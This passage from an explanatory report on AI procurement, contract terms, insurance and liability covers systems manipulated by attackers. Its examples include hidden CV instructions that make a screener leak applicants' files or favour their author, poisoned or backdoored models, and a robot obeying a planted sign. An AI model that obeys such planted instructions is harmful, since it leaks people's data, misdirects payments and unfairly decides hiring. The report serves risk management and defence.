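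| Make the screener resistant to attack | AI Act, Article 15 | On the screening firm, unless the system is exempt | From 2 December 2027 |
| Test before use, limit permissions, plan for attacks on AI | ETSI EN 304 223 | No | Since December 2025 |

Suppose a hidden line in a CV makes an AI screener email other applicants' files to the line's author. In March 2027, the employer would have to deal with the data protection authority. In March 2028, if the service is not exempt, the employer may also have to stop using the screener and inform both the screening firm and the market surveillance authority. If the line only wins its author an interview, the employer will probably not have to report it to any authority in either year, and the applicant who lost the place may never find out.

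## What can a buyer secure by contract, and what can it insure?

An employer that wants more protection than the law provides has to get it from its supplier, the screening firm, or from its insurer. The screening firm knows which model it uses, how it tested the service and what went wrong in the tests, while the employer sees only a demonstration and a price. The firm may itself know little about how the developer trained the model it rents.

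In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show what such a gap can do to a market. Suppose a secure screening service costs $30,000 a year to provide and is worth $40,000 to an employer, while an insecure one costs $20,000 and is worth $22,000. An employer that can't tell them apart will pay no more than their average value. If it believes half the services on sale are secure, it will pay up to $31,000, enough to keep the secure firm in business. If it believes only a third are secure, it will pay up to $28,000, and the secure firm will lose money on every sale. Once that firm leaves the market, employers can buy only the insecure service.

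After the sale, the screening firm can switch to a cheaper model that is easier to attack without the employer knowing. Documents that the employer reads before signing cannot protect it against a later switch, so it also needs continuing rights, such as notice of changes and permission to test.

A supplier can make its claims more believable by agreeing to pay if they turn out to be wrong. Suppose the contract gives the employer a $5,000 credit whenever hidden text in a real applicant's CV changes a score. A supplier that expects one case in five years would expect to pay $1,000 a year, while a supplier that expects four cases a year would expect to pay $20,000 and so has a strong reason to refuse the term. The credit only works if the employer looks for hidden text, since nobody else will report it.

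It makes little sense for a buyer to ask a supplier to promise that no attack will ever succeed, and a supplier that does promise this has probably not tested its product thoroughly. "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection," said Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks software for controlling AI agents, in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026).

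### What to ask for before signing

| Ask for | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A threat model | Whether the firm has thought of applicants as attackers | Whether its defences work |
| Results from attackers who adapted to the defences | How hard the tested version was to break | Later versions, and attacks nobody tried |
| An AI bill of materials | Which models, data and software the service contains | Whether those parts are clean |
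| The right to test | How the service handles the employer's own cases | Well-hidden backdoors |
| Notice of incidents and model changes | When to test again or stop using the service | Attacks the firm never notices |
| Logs | What the model read before it gave a score | Why it gave that score |
| An exit route | Whether the employer could leave quickly | Whether a rival service is any safer |

The threat model should come first because it determines what the firm tested. If it lists only hackers who steal passwords, the tests probably did not include a doctored CV. A threat model for a screening service should also cover a recruiter who exceeds their authority, another customer who submits bad records, and a tampered component.

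A red-team report is more useful if it explains what the attackers could see, how many attempts they made and whether they changed tactics after each failure. It should also describe the attacks that worked. A report with no successful attacks may mean only that the attackers gave up early.

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government, defines the machine learning version as a catalogue of the models, datasets, parameters and training configurations behind a system. For the CV screener, it might list the language model and its version, the software that extracts text from PDFs, the filter that looks for hidden instructions, and the hiring records the firm used for fine-tuning. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software bills of materials, now have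 fields for models and datasets, so a buyer can search the lists automatically.

A bill of materials is most useful when someone discovers a problem. If researchers announce that a popular free model contains a backdoor, an employer with bills of materials from all its suppliers can find out within minutes which services use the model. Without them, the employer has to write to each supplier and wait for a reply. If the screening firm rents a hosted model, it can list only what the developer tells it, which may be little more than a name and version number.

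The right to test needs careful wording because standard terms often forbid customers to try to bypass a model's safeguards, and an unauthorised attack on someone else's system may also be a crime. The employer therefore needs written permission from the screening firm, which may need permission from the model developer. The test should use the service as the employer has configured it, including its filters and connected tools. Testing cannot rule out the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues described, so the employer also needs terms on who pays if one is discovered.

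Many contracts define a security incident as unauthorised access to data, or its loss or disclosure. A hidden instruction in a job application that gets the applicant an interview may involve none of these. A better definition would include any case in which someone deliberately causes the service to give a wrong result or take an action the customer did not authorise. It should also cover attacks on other customers, since the same instruction may work against all of them.

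### Certificates and scores

Suppliers often offer a certificate instead of test results. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks, for example, that the organisation assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and keeps records. A screening firm could identify prompt injection as a risk, record why it accepts that risk, and keep its certificate even though its service is easy to fool. In the United States, many technology companies offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines controls such as access to systems but does not normally attack the model. Either document may also cover only some of the company's products, so the buyer should read the scope first.

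A claim to follow the UK code of practice is even harder to check. Sotiropoulos's guide does not explain how to verify that an organisation meets each provision, because standards bodies and the certification industry have their own processes for that.

Test scores can also mislead when the supplier runs too few attacks. If a supplier tries 50 attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6 per cent, because a service with that weakness would pass all 50 about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the supplier would need about 300 attacks with no successes. Both figures assume that the test attacks resemble those the service will face.

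A supplier can also choose which results to publish. Suppose attacks on a service succeed 5 per cent of the time and the supplier tests it with 20 attacks. The service has a 36 per cent chance of a perfect score, meaning it blocks all 20. If the supplier repeats the test on five slightly different versions, all equally weak, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 89 per cent. The supplier can then truthfully advertise that result. A buyer should ask for the results of every test run on the version it is buying.

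### US federal purchasing rules

Governments buy enough AI to demand terms that a single employer could not get. The main US policy is the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. It applies to contracts under solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then. It exempts national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain AI, such as word processors.

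Contracts under M-25-22 must let the agency evaluate the AI system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble the data the system handles in use and stay hidden from the supplier. Hiding the data prevents the supplier from training its model to pass the test, as it could with a published benchmark. OMB also encourages agencies to require a return to the previous version if a new one performs badly. Contracts must also make it practical to change supplier.

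M-25-22 does not name prompt injection, poisoning or any other form of manipulation. An agency could include doctored CVs in its hidden test data, but an agency that tested only honest CVs would also comply. In December 2025, a second OMB memorandum told agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral, which is separate from being resistant to attack.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that many federal agencies use, has since turned some of these aims into a contract clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, so a supplier cannot use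 a click-through agreement to take back a right. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time. Suppliers must also report, within seven days, a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its output worse. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. If the supplier takes two months to notice, the agency may use a weakened model for more than two months before it is told.

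The same clause requires a supplier that replaces a model to use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. A supplier that rents the model may not control the timing, so it must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the replacement as soon as it is available.

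In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one of its Claude models would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that took the full five business days to pass this on would have left its customer 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the replacement is ready and the customer already has a set of tests, which Zava regards as essential. OpenAI planned to shut down its evaluation tools on 30 November too, so a customer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests at the same time.

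For agents, the clause requires a summary of the intermediate actions and the sources consulted, as far as the system records them. This could help an investigator find the web page that misled an agent. The earlier June draft might have made that search harder. It required audit logs that did not capture any government data, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Such a rule protects privacy, but the buyer would have to keep its own copy of the text the model read.

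Neither Will nor Zava mentions any duty in the clause to resist prompt injection or poisoning. The testing right is broad enough to cover both, so protection will depend on whether agencies think to test for them.

### Defence, the EU and the UK

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, part of the annual US defence act passed in December 2025, calls for a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning and "adversarial tampering", with stricter measures where the risk is greater. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the Pentagon must write the framework into its contract rules and into CMMC, a programme that certifies contractors' cyber security.

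In August 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC certification programme, due to start on 10 November, while a task force reviews the programme, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). The suspension does not cancel the AI framework, but it removes a ready way to check that contractors follow it. In October the Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI, but Harper (2026) says in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that it is meant to support the president's directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

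In the EU, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model contractual clauses for AI in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Public bodies can choose to attach them to a contract, and a private employer could copy them. The full version follows the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so its cybersecurity terms cover the attacks listed in Article 15. It also gives the buyer a right to audit the supplier. The full version could be valuable before December 2027 because it lets the buyer bind the supplier to do things the law does not yet require. The clauses leave liability, payment and intellectual property to the rest of the contract, so they do not settle who pays after an attack.

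UK guidance covers the attacks in the most detail but has the least force. Sotiropoulos, writing partly for organisations that plan to buy AI services, covers data poisoning, backdoors, evasion and prompt injection. A separate UK procurement note on AI deals mainly with transparency, including whether suppliers used AI to write their bids.

| Rules | Force | Do they name manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
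| OMB M-25-22 | Binding on most US agencies | No |
| GSA clause | Binding in contracts that include it | Will and Zava report no such duty |
| Section 1513 (US defence) | Law, but contractors' duties depend on the framework | Yes, poisoning and adversarial tampering |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Voluntary | Yes, following Article 15 |
| UK code and guide | Voluntary | Yes, including prompt injection |

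### Who bears the loss under standard terms

Few employers have GSA's bargaining power, and most screening firms rent their models on the developer's standard terms. The business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025 each limited the developer's total liability, with some exceptions, to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also excluded liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and none promised that the model's answers would be correct.

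All three offered an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, but mainly for intellectual property claims. If a publisher sued a customer because the model had reproduced a copyrighted article, the developer would usually defend the case. The indemnity would not apply if an applicant's hidden instruction made the model leak other people's files. Customers gave indemnities too, which under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms covered claims about the material they submitted to the model. A CV is submitted material, so the screening firm might have to cover the developer's costs if a doctored CV led to a lawsuit.

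The employer's contract is with the screening firm, whose terms often follow the same pattern. Suppose the employer pays $20,000 a year, and a hidden instruction makes the screening system leak applicants' files, costing the employer $500,000 in legal advice, notifications and compensation. If the contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, the employer can recover at most $20,000, or 4 per cent of its loss. It would also have to prove that the firm broke the contract. A successful prompt injection may not prove that, because the firm probably never promised to stop them all.

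A higher cap helps only if the firm can pay. Suppose it has 200 customers like this employer and one attack harms them all. Even at $20,000 each, it could owe $4 million. If it paid the model developer $300,000 last year, it can recover no more than that from the developer. It would have to find at least $3.7 million elsewhere, which might bankrupt a small company. The employer should therefore ask for a higher cap for security incidents, which suppliers sometimes accept, and for proof of the firm's insurance.

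Courts do not enforce every limit on liability. In the UK, for example, a business that relies on its own standard terms may have to show that the limit is reasonable. But a lawsuit over $500,000 is slow and expensive, and an employer should not count on winning it.

Switching suppliers is sometimes a better remedy than suing. Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given customers of most cloud services the right to switch, normally with no more than two months' notice, and to take their data with them. The employer should make sure this data includes its settings and logs, and that the old supplier deletes any model it trained on the employer's records. It should also ask the new supplier which model it uses, since competing services may rent the same one.

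### How existing policies respond

Insurance can cover some of the losses that the contract leaves with the employer. Most policies predate concern about prompt injection and do not mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and nobody can be sure whether it applies until someone makes a claim. Insurers had the same problem with cyber attacks, and in 2019 the Lloyd's of London insurance market told its members to state clearly whether each policy covered such attacks.

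A cyber policy usually pays for investigating an incident, restoring data, lost business and claims over leaked personal information. Professional liability insurance covers a supplier whose mistakes harm its customers, and general liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to property. The table shows how a typical set of policies might respond, though each case would depend on the exact wording of the policy.

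| Result of the manipulation | Policy most likely to pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A weak applicant gets an interview | None | The loss is smaller than the excess (the part the customer pays) |
| The screener emails applicants' files to a stranger | The employer's cyber policy | Whether the incident counts as a security failure |
| An agent pays a false invoice | Crime policy, or the fraud section of a cyber policy | Whether the attacker had to deceive a person |
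| A poisoned screener rejects women | Employment practices policy | Whether the policy excludes AI |
| The employer sues the screening firm | The firm's professional liability policy | Whether the firm promised more than the law requires |
| A warehouse robot misreads an altered sign and injures a visitor | General liability policy | Whether an AI exclusion covers the robot |

Older policy wording may not cover the false invoice. Many fraud policies pay when an employee transfers money because of a fraudulent instruction, but if an AI agent pays the invoice without asking anyone, no employee has been deceived. An insurer might accept the claim anyway, but a company that lets an agent make payments should ask the insurer to confirm in writing that it covers such losses. The company should also check the limit for fraud, which is often much lower than the policy's other limits.

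A contract can also promise more than the supplier's insurance will cover. Professional liability policies often exclude losses that a company owes only because it agreed to pay them. If an employer persuades a small screening firm to accept unlimited liability for prompt injection, the firm's insurer may refuse to pay more than the firm would have owed without that agreement, and the firm could not pay the rest itself. A liability cap that the insurer has agreed to cover could be worth more to the employer.

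### AI exclusions and AI cover

Some insurers have decided to exclude AI outright. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies. The exclusions define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so they would probably apply to a CV screener built on a language model, even if it only returns a score.

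W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, went further in 2025 with an exclusion for some professional and management liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI. A screening firm with that exclusion would have almost no cover for its main business. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time.

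Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one attack could affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000 to manipulation each year. It will pay $500,000 a year on average. If the attacks are independent, it will receive about 10 claims in a typical year and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. If all the customers use the same model and one attack works on every system, it might pay nothing for 99 years and then $50 million in one. The average is the same, but the insurer has to survive the bad year. Real customers fall somewhere between these extremes, and insurers have few past claims from which to estimate where.

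Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2025 a company called Armilla began offering it, backed by insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. A policy triggered by a fall in average accuracy could suit an employer whose CV-screening tool gets worse after an update, but it would rarely pay out for manipulation. An employer might expect 7 hidden instructions among 10,000 CVs, and even if all of them succeeded, accuracy would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

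Some insurance policies do mention attacks on AI. In 2024 AXA XL introduced an addition to its cyber policies that covers data poisoning for companies building their own generative models. A firm that only rents a model might not qualify. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, sells insurance for AI agents together with a standard that requires testing against attacks. This arrangement could ease the employer's original problem, because an insurer that may have to pay for a successful attack has a reason to test the service properly and can hire specialists the employer could not afford. However, the insurer will test only for attacks that could cause losses it has agreed to pay for, and those losses may not include interviewing an applicant who did not merit it.

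Even a policy that mentions AI may not cover manipulation of the buyer's own system. Some of the earliest AI additions to policies mainly covered losses from criminals using AI, for instance to imitate a manager's voice. Before renewing, an employer should ask its insurer or broker for a written answer on specific cases, such as a CV that makes the AI screener leak files.

Suppliers in the EU have another reason to check their policies now, because member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that explicitly cover software and AI. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises companies throughout the supply chain to review their indemnities and make sure their insurance covers claims that arrive late. The standard liability period is 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Many professional liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in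 force, so a firm that stops buying cover may be uninsured when a claim arrives.

The employer has to describe its safeguards accurately to the insurer, whatever policy it buys. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court over a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, a US electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that only the firewall was protected this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. An employer could lose its cover in the same way if it tells its insurer that a recruiter reviews every AI score when recruiters only look at the top ten.

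## Who is liable when a manipulated system causes harm?

The attacker is liable for harm they cause on purpose, but a victim can seldom collect because the attacker may be unknown, live abroad or have no money. The victim will turn to the provider that built the system or the deployer that used it, and both will argue that someone else caused the harm. Contractual caps and insurance mostly determine how companies share a loss. Whether an outsider, such as a job applicant, can claim depends mainly on product liability, negligence and data protection law.

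Under the EU's new product rules, a defendant is still liable for harm caused by a defective product even if an attack contributed to it. But in a negligence case, the defendant is not liable if it took reasonable care or if the court finds the attack too unexpected. No court appears to have published a decision applying either rule to a manipulated AI system, so lawyers have to reason from the text of the laws and from older cases about burglars and hackers.

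### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It makes manufacturers liable without fault. The injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

EU law now treats software, including AI systems, as a product. According to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims, this applies however the software is delivered, whether as a program on a computer or a service on a website. An AI provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer.

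Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for the defects. A company that uses a free model with a backdoor in its product may therefore have to compensate the injured person and have no claim against the model's developer under the directive.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including cybersecurity requirements that affect safety and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

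Suppose someone tapes a printed instruction to a lamp post, and a delivery robot obeys it and drives into a pedestrian. The court would judge the whole robot, not just the model that read the instruction. The manufacturer might argue that nobody can make such a model immune to planted text, so the public is not entitled to expect immunity, but a simple collision sensor might have stopped the robot whatever the model had read. The manufacturer could not escape liability for an otherwise defective robot by putting a warning in the manual. Nor could the pedestrian win merely by showing that a rival sells a safer robot.

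### Proving the defect

The pedestrian still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which is hard for someone who has never seen the robot's software. Under the directive, once the pedestrian has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury.

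If a product lacks a legally required means of recording its operation, this is also a breach under the recitals and triggers the presumption against the manufacturer. A victim of manipulation may need this presumption because an attack can look just like an ordinary error.

Even with disclosure, a case may be too technical for the claimant to prove. If proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

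### When an attacker shares the blame

Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The robot's manufacturer would owe the pedestrian full compensation and could then try to recover the money from the attacker. A court may reduce the amount only for the injured person's own fault, for instance if the owner of a home robot carelessly ignored a security update and the robot then hurt them.

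A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect was caused by software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A provider that can update its system remotely therefore cannot use the defence merely because the attack was invented after the sale.

A defendant also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time. The defence is weak against claims about prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. It might work for a hidden backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are infeasible to find by testing. The claimant's best reply would be that the real defect was the lack of safeguards around the model, which anyone could have noticed.

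### Which losses count

Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Result of the manipulation | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot injures a pedestrian | Yes | Personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm |
| A home assistant deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes | Destruction of private data |
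| A home assistant unlocks the door and a thief takes jewellery | Unclear | The directive mentions damage and destruction, not theft |
| A shopping agent sends someone's savings to a fraudster | No | Purely financial loss |
| A CV screener leaks applicants' files | Not by itself | Infringement of privacy |
| A poisoned screener rejects women | Not by itself | Discrimination |
| An agent wipes a company's customer database | No | The victim is a company and the data is professional |

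The last four rows cover most of the harm that prompt injection seems likely to cause in an office. The directive is a strong law for robots, cars and medical devices, but it would do little for someone whose job application file leaked or who lost an interview to an applicant with a manipulated CV.

### Which companies count as manufacturers

A product's developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name or trademark on someone else's product. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The article also notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

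The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the developer of the language model inside a product. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. If a robot company connected a general-purpose model directly to the motors, it and the model's developer would probably disagree about whose design was to blame. If both are liable, the injured person can claim full compensation from either.

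If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Contracts cannot limit this liability to the injured person, so the liability caps in a developer's standard terms do not reduce what an injured pedestrian can claim. The one concession to small software companies is that a manufacturer using their software can agree not to seek reimbursement from them.

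A deployer can become a manufacturer without intending to. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops an AI product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. For example, a hospital that retrained a medical system on its own records, in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen, might be liable for an injury that the original manufacturer would otherwise have had to pay for.

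### The start date and the national laws

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the old law covered products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Older products stay under the old law, which was written before software of this kind existed. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and under the recitals a software update or an AI system's continued learning can be a substantial modification. If a robot company replaces the language model in its 2025 robots next year, the new rules may apply to those robots from then on.

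A directive takes effect through national laws, and several countries are late in passing them. By September 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament had its bill on the agenda for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed it that month, according to Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria had published only a ministerial draft, and Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

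These delays matter because an individual generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company. Someone injured in a country that is late to implement the directive may have to use the old law, ask the court to interpret that law in line with the directive, or sue the state for the delay. Bulgaria intends its law to apply retroactively.

National laws may also differ in substance. Finland will keep manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. Finland and Sweden also proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which could make AI cases easier for claimants to win there. Lanphear and colleagues, writing for lawyers who defend manufacturers, doubt that the directive permits this. The directive's text supports their doubt, since it forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless it provides otherwise.

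### Claims against a deployer

An ordinary deployer is not on the directive's list of liable companies. If a warehouse buys a robot and an attacker makes it injure a visitor, the visitor can claim from the robot's manufacturer without proving fault. To claim from the warehouse, the visitor normally has to show that it was careless. The warehouse cannot use the directive to recover its own losses. However, an insurer that has compensated the visitor may be able to take over the visitor's claim.

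The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help with such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of duty caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims based on fault therefore remain under the separate laws of the 27 member states, and the claimant usually has to prove every part of the claim.

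Leaked personal data is an important exception. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which hackers had taken data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful hack does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was adequate. The organisation can't escape liability merely because a third party committed the crime; it must show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can be a form of damage.

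If a hidden line in a CV made an AI screener email out other applicants' files, the employer would probably have to explain to a court why the screener could send email at all. An applicant who only lost an interview would have a much harder case, because they would have to show that they would otherwise have had the interview, and perhaps the job, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

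A customer with a contract can also sue for breach. If a bookkeeping firm promised to pay only genuine invoices, its client may not need to show carelessness when the firm's agent pays a false one. If the firm promised only to use reasonable care, the client must show that it was careless, as in a negligence case.

### What negligence requires

A US claimant generally has to prove five things: a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). English law is broadly similar. In the warehouse example, the owner owes visitors a duty of care and breaches it by acting less carefully than a reasonable owner would. Factual causation means that the visitor would not have been hurt but for that breach. The legally sufficient connection usually depends on foreseeability,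 which the attacker's involvement can affect.

Courts usually do not hold people liable for crimes committed by strangers, unless the crime is one the defendant should have guarded against. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked. A thief stole jewellery from the house, and the decorator had to pay. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), young people broke into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged the buildings next door. The owners were not liable, because they had not known about earlier break-ins and had no particular reason to expect a fire.

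A deployer that lets an AI agent read strangers' emails and make payments looks more like the decorator. Government agencies have warned about prompt injection for years, so a company would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. The cinema case is a better comparison for a firm that bought a reputable model and later discovered a backdoor of a kind nobody had seen in use.

In *Dittman v UPMC* (2018), hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania healthcare company and used it to file false tax returns. The state's supreme court let the employees' negligence claim go ahead. It reasoned that the employer had created the risk by collecting the data and storing it without adequate protection, so the hackers' crime did not remove its duty. An employer that collects CVs and gives them to a screener is in a similar position.

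*Dittman* was also unusual because the employees had lost money without injury or property damage. English and US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a contract or some other close relationship. A careless deployer may therefore not be liable to a stranger who lost only money.

### How much care is reasonable?

The US judge Learned Hand set out a famous test for negligence in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. In symbols, the condition is B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size.

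The test applies to the approval step for the invoice-paying agent described earlier if a bookkeeping firm runs the agent and the money belongs to its clients. Without approvals, the expected loss was $100,000 a year. If the firm makes 10,000 payments above $500 each year and approving each one takes two minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, approvals cost $20,000 a year. The improved screen that Hossain and colleagues designed took about twice as long to use, so approvals with it would cost about $40,000 a year.

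| Reviewers | Expected loss prevented | Cost | Is the precaution due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | $99,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues, new screen | $75,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | $45,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, all testers | $13,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more requests | $5,000 | $20,000 | No |

Whether the firm should require approvals depends on how well its staff review requests. If they approve nearly everything, the step costs more than it saves. The new screen is worth its cost even compared with the ordinary prompt, because it costs $20,000 more and prevents $30,000 more in losses. A firm that chose the cheaper prompt might therefore still be negligent.

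Other safeguards change the result. Suppose the firm's software limits total payments to new recipients to $5,000 a day, and someone would notice an attack within a day. Two successful attacks a year would then cost at most $10,000, so the cap prevents $90,000 of losses for very little money. Approvals could then save no more than $10,000, which would not justify their $20,000 cost. A court that considered only the missing approval step could wrongly find the firm careless.

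The Hand test also counts losses to other people. In the earlier example, an employer had reason to refuse a $30,000 security test because manipulated CVs cost it at most $27,000 a year. If honest applicants lost another $20,000 between them, the total would be $47,000, and a test that led the employer to prevent two thirds of that, about $31,000, would be worth buying. But a court could count the applicants' losses only if the employer owed them a duty to avoid such losses.

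Judges rarely have figures this neat, and English judges weigh the same factors without a formula. In manipulation cases, P is the hardest factor to estimate.

### Do published standards set the level of care?

A standard is evidence of what a reasonable organisation would do, but it doesn't usually decide the case. Common industry practice doesn't necessarily decide it either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court, in an opinion by Learned Hand, still held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution. A deployer therefore can't rely on the fact that most businesses using AI have no security practices for it.

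ETSI's standard and the UK code are voluntary, so ignoring them is not automatically negligent. A claimant could still cite them to show that the risk was well known and that limiting an agent's permissions was ordinary advice. A defendant could cite the same documents, or David C's warning that prompt injection may never go away, to argue that a successful attack does not prove carelessness. That argument would be much stronger if the company had followed the rest of the advice and kept records to prove it.

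Binding rules have more effect on liability. In many US states, breaking a safety law can establish negligence if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement. Article 15 of the AI Act could become such a requirement for some high-risk products, though courts will have to decide which of its provisions concern safety. A provider that follows a harmonised standard could still face a claim.

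### The United States

US product liability law is mainly state law. Sellers can be strictly liable for defective products, but courts have disagreed for decades about whether software is a product or a service. No US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. The ruling supports treating at least some AI applications as products, but it came early in the case, and nobody had manipulated the chatbot.

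Consumer protection law can apply to companies that criminals have attacked. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took data on more than 619,000 customers. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission's case against Wyndham continue, rejecting the company's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. Unfairness depends partly on whether the harm to consumers outweighs the benefits, so the legal test resembles the Hand test. Individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, but many state laws allow similar claims. A supplier that advertised its agent as immune to prompt injection would also risk a claim for deception.

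US law also differs from the EU directive in that many states let jurors assign a percentage of the fault to someone who is not in court, including an unknown criminal. If jurors assign 80 per cent to the attacker and each defendant pays only its own share, the victim of a $100,000 loss may recover only $20,000. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, recommends that defendants who failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm also pay the attacker's share, but not every state follows this rule.

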